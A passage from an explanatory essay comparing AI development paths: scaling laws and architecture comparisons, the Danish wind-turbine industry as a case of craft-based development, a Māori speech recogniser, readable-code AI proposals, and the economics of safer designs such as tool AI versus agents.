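These cases count against the view that scaling won through a head start. In speech and vision, the older methods had the experts and decades of work behind them, and they lost anyway. In Arthur's model, a technology that far behind can't catch up unless something external changes the payoffs. Cheaper computation changed them, and the general methods gained more from it than the older methods.

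But Sutton's list leaves out general methods that failed. Genetic programming, which develops computer programs through random changes and selection, can use any amount of computation. John Koza, one of its pioneers, ran it on a 1,000-processor cluster in 1999, yet it remained a minority method. A successful method must efficiently turn extra computation into better results, and only experiments can show which methods do.

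The lesson also counts against only some of the alternatives, such as hand-written rules. Like transformers, state-space models and LeCun's world models learn from data and can use more computation, so Sutton's history gives no reason to prefer transformers to either.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within days that the winning programs still needed a lot of human ingenuity. People had labelled the training photographs and designed the convolutional networks that then dominated computer vision. (These networks apply the same small filters across the whole image, so they can recognize a cat wherever it appears.) Brooks wanted to compare methods by the total resources they require, including this human work. Some of these examples now support Sutton, because transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and LLMs learn from text that nobody has labelled.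 But that text contains an enormous amount of human knowledge, so LLMs are not a pure example of the lesson.

### What a scaling law predicts

Sutton's essay offers no way to calculate how much extra computation helps. A scaling law does. It is a formula that predicts how a model's loss falls as developers enlarge the model and train it on more data. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that really comes next. As *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) recounts, Kaplan and colleagues found such patterns for language in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues combined model size and data in a single formula in 2022:

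*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94. A model with ten times the parameters and data would need about 100 times the computation, and its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or 1.81. On average, the first loss is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens, and the second to choosing among 6.1. The avoidable part of the loss, which is the part above 1.69, has halved. Another hundredfold increase in computation would halve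 it again, lowering the loss by only about 0.06.

A scaling law fitted to transformers supports the merit explanation, because it shows that extra computation reliably helps. It also helps explain lock-in, because a company deciding where to invest a billion dollars has a forecast for transformers and none for other methods. But the law doesn't show how other methods would scale, and their error might be lower or fall faster as computation increases.

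### Comparing designs at equal computation

Researchers can test part of the head-start explanation. If transformers lead because so many people have refined them, a transformer without those refinements should lose most of its advantage. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this experiment, comparing small transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the recurrent networks that led language modelling before 2017.

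The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the computing budgets of 2017, the gap was about 77 times. A "retro" transformer trained without four later refinements was somewhat less efficient than the modern one, but it improved with scale at almost the same rate. Together, all the refinements the researchers tested cut the computation needed by a factor of less than ten, and most cut it by a factor of less than two.

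Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM. The switch to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes only about 2.6. Ho and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated the transformer's advantage at about sevenfold in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, but the advantage grows with the compute budget, so no single figure can describe it.

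Years of tuning don't explain why the transformer beat the LSTM, because in 2017 the transformer was new and the LSTM was 20 years old. But the researchers compared it with the LSTM of 2017, not with later variants. Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, has since helped to redesign it so that a GPU can process a whole text at once during training. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), by Hochreiter's group, reports that the new version reached a lower loss than transformers for the same computation, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The group has an interest in that outcome, but the result still suggests that much of the 77-fold gap came from fixable faults that few people tried to fix while transformers were doing so well.

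Something similar happened in image recognition after transformers had overtaken convolutional networks. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a modern convolutional network on about 4 billion images, using up to 110,000 hours of TPU time. After further training on ImageNet, it labelled 90.4% of the test images correctly, about as many as transformers trained with similar amounts of computation.

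State-space models are worse than transformers at copying exactly from a text because of their design. In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, trained state-space models and a transformer with 8 billion parameters each on the same data. The state-space models did as well or better on many tests, but when asked for a number from a phone book they had just read, they often got several digits right and the others wrong. These models keep what they have read in a summary of fixed size, which can't hold every detail. More investment in the same design wouldn't change that, but adding a few transformer layers does, which is why hybrids of the two have become popular.

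These results suggest that the choice of network has mattered less than the transformer's dominance implies. Training data may have mattered more than the network. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a scale of 10^19 operations, six years of better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new design that learns from text could probably use the better data immediately, which would give it part of scaling's head start.

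Other parts would be harder to copy. Patel and Han think model research's main achievement was making very large training runs possible, for example by keeping memory from running out or adjustments to the weights from growing out of control. A new design might have its own versions of these problems, which wouldn't appear in a small test. Patel and Han's results for data might not carry over to large models either, because a big network has room for material that would waste a small one's capacity.

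Models with built-in knowledge can still outperform more general ones when that knowledge is exactly right. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) compares an ordinary transformer with EquiformerV2, whose design builds in the fact that rotating a material doesn't change its energy. Even with plenty of computation, the transformer's loss was eight times as high, though there were too few transformer runs to establish a reliable scaling law. Sutton would presumably expect the advantage to be temporary. DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, dropped the rotational symmetry built into AlphaFold 2 and was more accurate, but it also differed from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways.

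These experiments compare only neural networks, so the results concern differences within deep learning. Nobody can run the same test on a hand-written rule system, which has no weights to train and no use for 10^19 operations. Sutton would call that the basic defect of such systems, but their builders might answer that nobody has put comparable effort into finding a way for them to use more computation.

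Giving each approach equal computation in a test also doesn't correct for unequal development. The test compares the versions that exist today, and nobody knows what a rival would look like after decades of equal investment. The redesigned LSTM shows why it is risky to judge a rival's potential by its old version.

### Better for whom

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 8-fold or 77-fold, depending on the budget, so comparing them requires deciding which budget matters. Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that such decisions involve social and political values as well as technical ones.

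On their account, the rise of deep learning also shifted attention to tests with plenty of data and computing power, and to accuracy rather than readability. These standards favor organisations that own large computers, and make it easier to overlook the loss of privacy when companies collect more data and the environmental harm from using it.

Dotan and Milli also describe how researchers protect a method they are committed to. If a neural network fails, they can blame a shortage of data or computation and keep their faith in neural networks. Supporters of neglected approaches can likewise always blame a shortage of money. Either excuse may be true, but it is worth little without a prediction, such as how well the method will do with ten times the resources.

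The argument doesn't make every ranking arbitrary. A mathematical proof is valid regardless of who owned the computer that found it, and a method that finds proofs no other method can find is better at mathematics by anyone's standards. But people rely on their values when they conclude that it is therefore the better way to build AI. A hospital that has to explain each decision, or a country that doesn't want to depend on a few foreign companies, could accept every benchmark score and still choose a different approach.

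### The sceptics' record

Scaling's merit also depends on how far it can go. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The respondents knew the subject well, but academics had less experience than company researchers of training the largest systems, and perhaps more reason to hope that other kinds of work would matter.

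Several people who had helped to create modern AI shared these doubts. LeCun argued that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and acting. Sutskever said in 2025 that models learn from far more examples than people need and still generalise much worse. In an interview that year, Sutton said that LLMs imitate what people have written instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If they do, LLMs will be another example of the bitter lesson, as a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken by a more general one.

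OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, disappointed many people in February 2025, and GPT-5 used less computation in pre-training than GPT-4.5 had. Both events seemed to support the sceptics. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggested that this was a pause in the growth of pre-training, with two causes. Continuing the earlier trend would have required a run of 10^27 operations, which would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn computation into ability.

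The pause ended in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a private collection of the company's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. These figures aren't comparable with Chinchilla's, because code is more predictable than ordinary text. A model with a loss of about 0.76 then began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

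Steady growth in computation can't explain this. Under the scaling law above, each hundredfold increase improves the loss by only about half as much as the one before, so the curve should flatten. The simplest explanation is a backlog. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) says that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research and extra computing power at about the same time. The average rate of improvement supports this to some extent. The loss fell by roughly 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, so progress was unusually slow in the slow years as well as unusually fast in recent months. OpenAI also attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to AI automating the work.

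The measurement could be partly to blame. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Mowshowitz also notes that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Those gains came almost entirely from post-training, especially reinforcement learning that taught models to reason through a problem before answering.

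Figures from Anthropic make the same point. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, three OpenAI models had almost the same loss but very different scores on an index of overall ability:

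| Model | Pre-training loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below o1 and o3, which were trained to reason. IT之家 also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, a level the largest runs had probably passed the year before. Much of the recent progress therefore came from new ideas and not just larger runs.

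Some of that progress may have come in a single step. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on a similar index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. The writer suggests that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale training of models to reason. If so, the next speed-up may need another new idea.

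In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on scale, gives much of the credit for that progress to symbolic tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. He also objects that METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete, which had reached 16 hours, requires success only half the time. Tools may well explain some of the progress on long tasks, but they can't directly explain the fall in pre-training loss, which measures the network without tools.

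The sceptics were right that bigger pre-training runs weren't enough. But reinforcement learning is also a general method that uses more computation, so its success fits both *The Bitter Lesson* and DeepMind's broad definition of the current paradigm. OpenAI released o1 six months before the AAAI published its survey, so training models to reason was already a current approach by then. Those who expected progress to stall soon were wrong, but it is hard to judge whether the 76% were right because people disagree about what would count as general intelligence.

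Scaling's continued progress is weak evidence that it pushed out its rivals on merit. A method that gets most of the money and talent is likely to keep improving even if a better one exists, as light-water reactors did for decades. But supporters of a rival method can no longer count on scaling to stop improving. They will have to show that their method gains more from extra computation or offers something scaled systems lack.

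## Craft-based development against large programmes

Even the developers of scaled systems can't fully explain how those systems work, so some critics of scaling would prefer AI to be built by people who understand what they are making and improve it a little at a time. The best evidence that such people can beat a much richer competitor comes from wind power.

### What makes development craft-based

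Craft-based development means building in small steps, by people who understand the parts, with quick feedback from use:

- Small steps: each version changes little enough for the builders to work out what caused a new fault.
- Understanding of the parts: the builders know what each part does and what will probably happen if it breaks. They don't need a theory, just as a carpenter can know where a beam will crack without calculating the stress.
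- Quick feedback: users report faults to people who can change the design, and those people act on the reports in the next version.

The definition of craft doesn't require a project to be small, old-fashioned or hand-made. A Danish school used largely craft methods to build what was then the largest wind turbine in the world. Small or hand-made projects can also fail the definition. A student who trains a small neural network on a laptop can't explain its weights any better than OpenAI can. *An overview of the history of wind turbine development* (Gipe and Möllerström, 2022) describes Terry Mehrkam, who built turbines in a Pennsylvania backyard in the 1970s. He started with a machine too big for his skills, didn't change the design after several had spun out of control, and died trying to stop one.

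Supporters of craft-based development expect it to reveal faults early, because many small machines run for more hours in total than one large one. If a part fails about once in 10,000 hours, 500 small turbines running 3,000 hours a year each will have about 150 failures a year. A single large turbine that runs for 420 hours, as Germany's biggest one did in the 1980s, has about a 4% chance of having one.

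The usual objection to craft-based development is that it doesn't scale. Mistakes cost more as the product gets bigger, and eventually it has too many parts for a few people to know them all.

### Aerospace firms and Danish workshops

After the 1973 oil embargo, several governments paid for research into wind power. The American programme, which NASA ran with the Department of Energy, hired companies such as Boeing and General Electric. It aimed for very large turbines because planners expected them to produce cheaper electricity.

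An early model, the Mod-0A, could generate 200 kilowatts. General Electric's Mod-1, which followed in the late 1970s, could generate ten times as much. Its low-frequency noise disturbed people in the valleys below, and it was scrapped without logging any operating hours. Boeing's Mod-2 was bigger still. A Californian utility bought one that was available for operation 37% of the time, while a commercial turbine needs to be available more than 98% of the time. The utility eventually demolished it with explosives in front of television crews.

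Germany's Growian was a 3,000-kilowatt turbine with a rotor 100 metres across. It was based on earlier work by the engineer Ulrich Hütter, who had recommended an 80-metre rotor and a third of the power, but the contractor wanted something grander. The planned tower was too tall for any existing crane. According to Gipe's review of Matthias Heymann's *Die Geschichte der Windenergienutzung 1890-1990 (The History of Wind Energy Utilization 1890-1990)*, Germany spent 87 million marks, or about $55 million, on the turbine, which ran for 420 hours.

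Danish wind power restarted with a carpenter, Christian Riisager, who connected a home-made turbine to the grid in 1975 without asking permission. He copied the main features of a turbine the engineer Johannes Juul built at Gedser in the 1950s, and soon began selling 22-kilowatt machines.

In the same year, students, teachers and volunteers at the Tvind School began a turbine with a 54-metre rotor. They used a ship's propeller shaft and a gearbox from a Swedish copper mine, and got help from engineers at the Technical University of Denmark. They also borrowed Hütter's method of fixing fibreglass blades to the hub. The turbine cost less than a tenth as much as one that the Danish programme later built at Tjæreborg, and it was still running in 2021. Gipe and Möllerström list the hours that the large turbines of the period operated:

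| Turbine | Country | Power (kW) | Hours of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mod-1 | United States | 2,000 | 0 |
| Growian | Germany | 3,000 | 420 |
| Mod-2 (California) | United States | 2,500 | 8,658 |
| Mod-5b | United States | 3,200 | 20,561 |
| Tjæreborg | Denmark | 2,000 | 44,000 |
| Näsudden II | Sweden | 3,000 | 61,469 |
| Tvind | Denmark | 1,000 | 103,000 |

Tvind had more years to accumulate operating hours, and the 1993 Swedish machine shows that a government programme could succeed on a later attempt. But Tvind was a one-off, and today's industry grew out of much smaller turbines. Erik Grove-Nielsen, a young entrepreneur, bought a mould for small blades from the school and sold blades to anyone who wanted to build a turbine. In the autumn of 1978, two turbines with these blades spun too fast and destroyed themselves. Grove-Nielsen stopped production and added blade tips that turn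 sideways to act as brakes, an idea from Juul's old machine. He was selling the new blades that winter.

In this case, craft-based development worked as its supporters say it should. The loss was small, the cause was clear, and the fix took months. One of the wrecked turbines belonged to the machinist Karl Erik Jørgensen, who had built it with Henrik Stiesdal. Vestas, a farm equipment maker, later bought their improved design and is now one of the world's largest turbine manufacturers.

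Users also influenced the design. Gipe (2001), in *European Experience*, reports that the Danish Windmill Owners Association, formed in 1978, demanded a fail-safe brake on every turbine. It also published reliability figures and made manufacturers honour their guarantees. Denmark was small enough for companies to service turbines from the factory, so designers soon heard what had broken.

American designers got much less feedback. Sovacool and Sawin (2010), in *Creating Technological Momentum*, cite a research director whose company got it only through lawsuits. Some American firms had a two-year backlog of orders in the early 1980s and repaired faulty turbines instead of improving the design.

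### What explains the Danish success

Sovacool and Sawin report that the United States spent twenty times as much as Denmark on wind research between 1975 and 1988, yet by 1990 Danish manufacturers had supplied 45% of the world's turbine capacity. *Systemic Innovation in a Distributed Network* (Andersen and Drejer, 2006) puts the Danish share of the world market in the late 1980s at more than 80%. The figures probably differ because the 80% figure counts sales in those years, after many American manufacturers had failed, while the 45% figure counts all the turbines standing by 1990.

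*Bricolage versus breakthrough* (Garud and Karnøe, 2003) calls the Danish approach to wind turbines "bricolage", French for making do with what is at hand, and the American one "breakthrough". Turbine size alone doesn't explain why the Danish approach did better, because the American government also funded research on small turbines, and that didn't produce a viable turbine either. According to the paper, the government spent about $486 million on wind research from 1974 to 1992 and set aside a quarter of it for small turbines. If the split was similar throughout, that quarter came to about $120 million, roughly five times Denmark's whole research budget.

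Being in Denmark wasn't enough for a programme to succeed either. Denmark had a top-down programme for large turbines, which involved the energy ministry, the power companies and the Technical University. Graversen, in *From tendencies to genuine innovation policy*, notes that this programme received by far the most resources but had no market for its machines. Karnøe (2012), in *How disruptive is wind power?*, also judges the arrangements for large turbines much worse than those for small ones. However, Denmark's large turbine at Tjæreborg ran far longer than its American and German counterparts, as the table shows.

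Heymann attributes the different results to national styles of engineering. Germany and the United States had better science, but their designers borrowed from aircraft, which are light and fast and get hours of skilled maintenance for every hour in the air. A wind turbine has to run unattended for months. Danish firms were used to making farm machinery, and their turbines weighed about twice as much per unit of rotor area as most American ones. Gipe and Möllerström suspect that Danish turbines would have failed too if Denmark had had an aircraft industry.

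A style of engineering also needs supportive institutions and policies. Hesse, in *Windwerkerei*, describes German activists who built simple turbines along Danish lines between 1975 and 1990 but had less success than the Danes. Danish builders had a state test station from 1978. Buyers could get a 30% subsidy only for models the station had approved, so every manufacturer had to bring its turbine there. Graversen explains that the station's staff spread good ideas from one competitor to another. Denmark also required power companies to connect turbines and buy their electricity at a good price.

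The biggest market was in California, where federal and state tax credits covered close to half the cost of a turbine. Sovacool and Sawin say that more than 95% of the world's new turbines went there between 1981 and 1985. The credits were so generous that, according to *Path Creation* (Karnøe and Garud, 2012), investors made money even on turbines that produced hardly any electricity. A strong dollar also made Danish machines cheap. By the end of the decade, California had nearly 11,000 turbines, more than 4,600 of them Danish.

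California's subsidies explain how a group of Danish workshops became an export industry so quickly, but not why Danish turbines outlasted most American ones, since both kinds qualified. When the credits ended, most American manufacturers collapsed and many Danish ones went bankrupt, but the Danish industry still had buyers at home. Some American turbines also lasted. US Windpower, a private company, had more than 4,000 in California, and most were still working in 2014, long after the company had failed.

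### When the turbines outgrew the workshop

Hendry and Harborne (2011), in *Changing the view of wind power development*, argue that science-based research came back as the Danish wind industry developed and was "ultimately decisive for long-term success", although the story is often told as a victory of tinkerers over scientists. Events reversed the textbook order, in which scientists develop a technology and experience then makes it cheaper.

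As wind turbines have grown, it has become harder to learn by building and breaking them. In the early 1980s, a typical commercial turbine had a 15-metre rotor and produced 65 kilowatts. By the early 2020s, it had a 160-metre rotor and produced 4,500 kilowatts. A workshop can afford to wreck a 22-kilowatt prototype to find out what is wrong with it, but nobody wants to do the same with a machine 200 times as powerful. Peter Karnøe, who has studied the industry for decades, gives the same reason for thinking that learning through failure no longer works so well.

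The early firms did no formal research, according to Andersen and Drejer, but by the late 1990s Danish manufacturers were applying for many more patents. By 2004, Vestas had absorbed one large Danish rival, and the German engineering group Siemens had bought another.

Denmark's turbine workshops had scientists nearby from early on, with working turbines to study, so science did not simply follow craft. Heymann and Nielsen (2013), in *Hybridization of Electric Utility Regimes*, credit meteorologists at Denmark's atomic research centre with a method for predicting how much wind a site would get, under a research programme that began in 1976. *Path Creation* cites a judgment that 12 of the 25 most important reports on turbine design in the 1980s came from the Danish test station.

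The Danish wind turbine design outlasted the craft methods that produced it. *Innovation paths in wind power* (Lema, Nordensvärd and colleagues, 2014) found that the "Danish Design" was still the global standard, though many German turbines did without a gearbox. Craft builders had developed a working turbine, and large firms with research departments then made it bigger. If a craft-built AI system ever became good enough to compete at the frontier, large firms could scale it up in the same way, and the result might lack the qualities users had liked in the original.

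### Skilled production as a rival to mass production

Wind power could be an unusual case, but *Historical Alternatives to Mass Production* (1985), by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, makes a similar argument about industry in general. Mass production uses specialised machines and less-skilled workers to make large numbers of the same product. Sabel and Zeitlin described a rival system, flexible specialisation, in which skilled workers use general-purpose machines and switch between products as demand changes.

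Silk weavers in Lyon used the Jacquard loom, which read its pattern from punched cards, so weavers could change the pattern by changing the cards. Cutlery makers in Sheffield and Solingen also kept up with new technology for generations while working in small firms. These districts depended on local institutions that trained workers and discouraged firms from competing through low wages or shoddy goods. Sabel and Zeitlin concluded that mass production prevailed partly because of politics and the structure of markets, and not only because of efficiency.

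Karel Williams and colleagues objected in *The End of Mass Production?* (1987) that real companies don't divide neatly into the two types. For instance, car makers with assembly lines produced many variants and reused much of their equipment when models changed. Bennett Harrison argued in *Lean and Mean* (1994) that large companies often controlled the networks of small firms that others admired.

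The Danish turbine industry fits both sides of this argument. By 1981, about twenty manufacturers in four countries were using blades of Grove-Nielsen's design, and most of their other parts came from suppliers who also served other industries, much as in Sabel and Zeitlin's districts. Large companies later took over, as Harrison would have expected. The historical cases show that skilled production could compete for decades where customers wanted variety. They are weaker evidence that it could have done so in goods that people bought mainly on price, because nobody can test how it would have fared under different politics in the nineteenth century.

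### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI companies have developed their models more as Vestas, the Danish manufacturer, developed its turbines than as NASA did, though they lack Vestas's understanding of the parts. NASA moved to a turbine ten times as powerful before the previous one was reliable. AI companies enlarged their models over several generations, most of which worked, and hundreds of millions of people now use the results and complain about them.

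The output of small turbines also adds up in a way that the abilities of small models don't. A hundred 55-kilowatt turbines can produce about as much electricity as one 5,500-kilowatt turbine, and if one breaks, the other 99 keep running. A hundred small language models that can't follow a long proof usually can't follow it together either. Large turbines were also poor value at first. The German aircraft company MBB found that its bigger turbines cost more per square metre of rotor than its smaller ones, whereas AI companies have had good reason, based on scaling laws, to expect better results from a bigger model.

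Feedback is also harder to interpret in AI than in wind power. A turbine's owner can read the meter and see a broken blade, but someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may believe it and be satisfied. Craft-based development therefore has its best chance in AI where a small system can do the whole job and its users can easily tell when it makes a mistake.

### A speech recogniser for Māori

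Speech recognition in a minority language meets both conditions. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had an archive of recordings of native speakers and wanted to transcribe it. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read sentences aloud, producing around 310 hours of speech in ten days. Its staff used the recordings to train a speech recogniser with DeepSpeech, open-source software from Mozilla. Te Hiku later switched to tools from Nvidia and reported about 92% accuracy.

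In 2022, OpenAI trained its first Whisper speech recogniser on 680,000 hours of audio in many languages, about 2,200 times as much as Te Hiku had used. More than a thousand of those hours were labelled as Māori, and Te Hiku asked where they had come from and who had agreed to their use.

Te Hiku's project is only partly craft by the definition above. Its staff improved the system in steps, and the people who supplied the recordings could tell for themselves when it got a word wrong. They also knew who was speaking in the recordings and whether the pronunciation was right. But the recogniser is a neural network, and Te Hiku can't explain its weights any more than OpenAI can explain Whisper's. The project therefore offers an alternative to people who object to scaling because it uses people's data without permission, but not to those who object to its opacity.

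Like the Danish workshops, Te Hiku bought or borrowed the parts it couldn't make. This is cheap, but it is risky when the supplier has other priorities. Gearbox makers had plenty of customers and kept making gearboxes, but Mozilla stopped developing DeepSpeech, which Te Hiku used.

Te Hiku's project has survived in a niche, but its accuracy may not protect it in the long run, since a large company could catch up by collecting more Māori speech. Control over its data is a firmer advantage. Te Hiku lets others use the data only on terms meant to benefit Māori, which gives people who care about that a reason to stay with it even if a foreign system makes fewer mistakes.

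### AI that people could read

Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie proposed an approach closer to full craft in *Constructability* (2024). They suggested that AI systems could help write a general AI as ordinary program code, which people could read and correct piece by piece, instead of training it as one huge network. The program could still use small trained networks for narrow jobs such as recognising objects in pictures.

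The obvious objection to craft-based development used to be the amount of work, which had defeated the builders of symbolic language systems. That objection is much weaker now that AI agents can write or rewrite programs of hundreds of thousands of lines in a few weeks. A small group may soon be able to attempt what would once have needed a large company and several years, and could throw away a bad design and start again.

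Making code easier to produce doesn't solve the other problems, though. People recognise a face or a sarcastic remark without knowing how they do it, so they can't easily tell a programmer, human or AI, what to write. Rules also interfere with each other. A thousand rules form about 500,000 pairs, and ten thousand form about 50 million, so ten times as many rules can need a hundred times as much checking. Good design reduces this by keeping most rules separate, but everyday language is harder to divide this way. Nobody has yet shown that readable code can match a large model across general tasks.

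People might not understand a large program that AI agents keep rewriting. Suppose a careful reader gets through 300 lines of unfamiliar code an hour. A million-line program would take about 3,300 hours to read, or roughly two years of full-time work. If AI agents then rewrote 1% of it every day, keeping up would take 33 hours of reading a day, or five people working full time. They would probably fall behind and begin to approve changes because the tests had passed.

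Reading every line of a program may not be enough to understand it. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers carry an understanding of a program that its text and documentation can't fully convey. He described a team that took over a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The team had the complete code, the documentation and advice from the original programmers, but still proposed changes that would have wrecked the design. The original programmers saw the problem immediately. When an AI agent writes the program, there may be no original programmers to ask. People can ask another AI system to explain the code, but then they have to trust the kind of opaque network they were trying to avoid.

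This standard shouldn't be too strict, because no single person understands all of a modern operating system or a large wind turbine either. Engineers divide the work so that somebody understands each part and the parts affect each other only in known ways. A company could do the same with AI-written code by giving every part a human owner and rejecting any change the owner can't explain. Development could then go no faster than people can read the code, and the company would lose much of the speed that had made the project affordable.

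The proposal also relies on scaled systems to write the code, so it could hardly have begun without the approach it is meant to replace. If the result were good enough, people could stop using the network that wrote it. Otherwise, they would still have readable programs for narrower jobs where hand-written rules have stayed in use, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit.

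## Safer designs and the price of safety

Many people who want AI made of readable parts want it because they expect it to be safer. A common argument in AI safety is that this won't protect a design from its rivals, and may even be the reason it loses. The argument has three premises:

- A safer design has a safety cost, which is what it gives up in performance, money or time against the best unsafe rival. Researchers often call this an alignment tax.
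- Developers and buyers choose performance.
- Nothing shields the safer design from competition.

If all three premises are true, customers pick the unsafe rival, and increasing returns then widen its lead. Even a small disadvantage from safety could be enough to cause this, since small early leads determined which technology won in Arthur's model. But each premise is false in some markets.

### How much safety costs

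Some safety techniques bring enough commercial benefit to cover their cost. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that rewarding models for answers that people prefer began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful. Companies therefore adopted it willingly.

A design can also score worse on a test and still be worth more to a buyer who needs reliability. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans to read. A bold system reads them all and gets 930 right, but doesn't indicate which 70 are wrong, so a doctor still has to check every scan. A cautious system reads 800, gets 792 right, and passes the other 200 to a doctor. A leaderboard that counts unanswered scans as failures would score the cautious system at 79% and the bold one at 93%. But if the hospital can tolerate eight errors, the cautious system saves its doctors four-fifths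 of the work.

A wholly new design is more likely to have drawbacks. Delaney and colleagues think that demonstrably safe systems may be simpler and less capable than others, at least initially. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, sees commercial pressure against such designs. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he says that most leading laboratories keep betting on autonomous agents because of the prospect of immediate profits and lower costs.

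### Tools against agents

Building systems that can't act on their own probably means giving up the most for safety. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers build "tool AI", which works out an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. A route planner, for example, suggests a route but doesn't also drive the car, as an agent would.

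The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. The first is that waiting for people slows the work down. Suppose a job has 500 steps, each of which takes the software a second to work out and a person two minutes to approve. With a tool, the job takes nearly 17 hours of somebody's time, while an agent finishes it in under ten minutes. The second is that agents learn more. A tool has to learn from whatever people give it, while an agent can choose which data to look up, which experiment to run and how long to think about a hard step, and can improve by seeing the results.

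Much of what has happened since supports Gwern. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes how companies now give models problems with checkable answers and reward them for the series of actions that leads to a solution. On a test of real software engineering problems, the best score rose from 2% in early 2024 to 71.7% that December. Delaney and colleagues give the example of a system that manages a supply chain. It has to make complicated plans and pursue its objectives persistently. Those tendencies also worry people about agents, but a developer who removes them removes much of what the customer is paying for.

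In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, argued that very capable AI doesn't have to be a single agent with lasting goals. Developers could instead build a large collection of services, each of which does a limited task with limited time and resources. A company that wanted a new engine could have one service propose designs, another simulate them and a third look for faults, while people chose between the results. Some services could develop new services. Drexler expected such a collection to do anything useful that a unified agent could do. If so, developers could avoid building the agent without giving up performance.

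Drexler's proposal lets a service take many actions within its task, so it isn't a defence of pure tools. Today's AI partly fits his picture, because customers mostly give agents limited jobs and often give large jobs to a team of them. But the same general model usually does all the work, whereas Drexler expected specialised systems. Gwern's point about waiting also applies when a person has to choose which service to run next. If a project needs a thousand of these decisions a day, the person making them slows it down, and the company has a reason to hand the decisions to an agent too.

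### Who has to bear the losses

Even if the safety cost is real, a buyer may pay it to avoid accidents. Suppose a chemical company is choosing an AI system to run its plants. These figures are invented:

- The fast system saves the company $10 million a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident.
- The cautious system saves $8 million a year and has a 0.1% chance.
- An accident does $500 million of harm to the company, its neighbours and everyone else.

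The safety cost is $2 million a year. Expected accident losses are $5 million a year with the fast system and $0.5 million with the cautious one, so the cautious system leaves society $2.5 million a year better off. Which one the company prefers depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Fast system, $ million a year | Cautious system, $ million a year |
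|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 44% | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 60% | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 7.5 |

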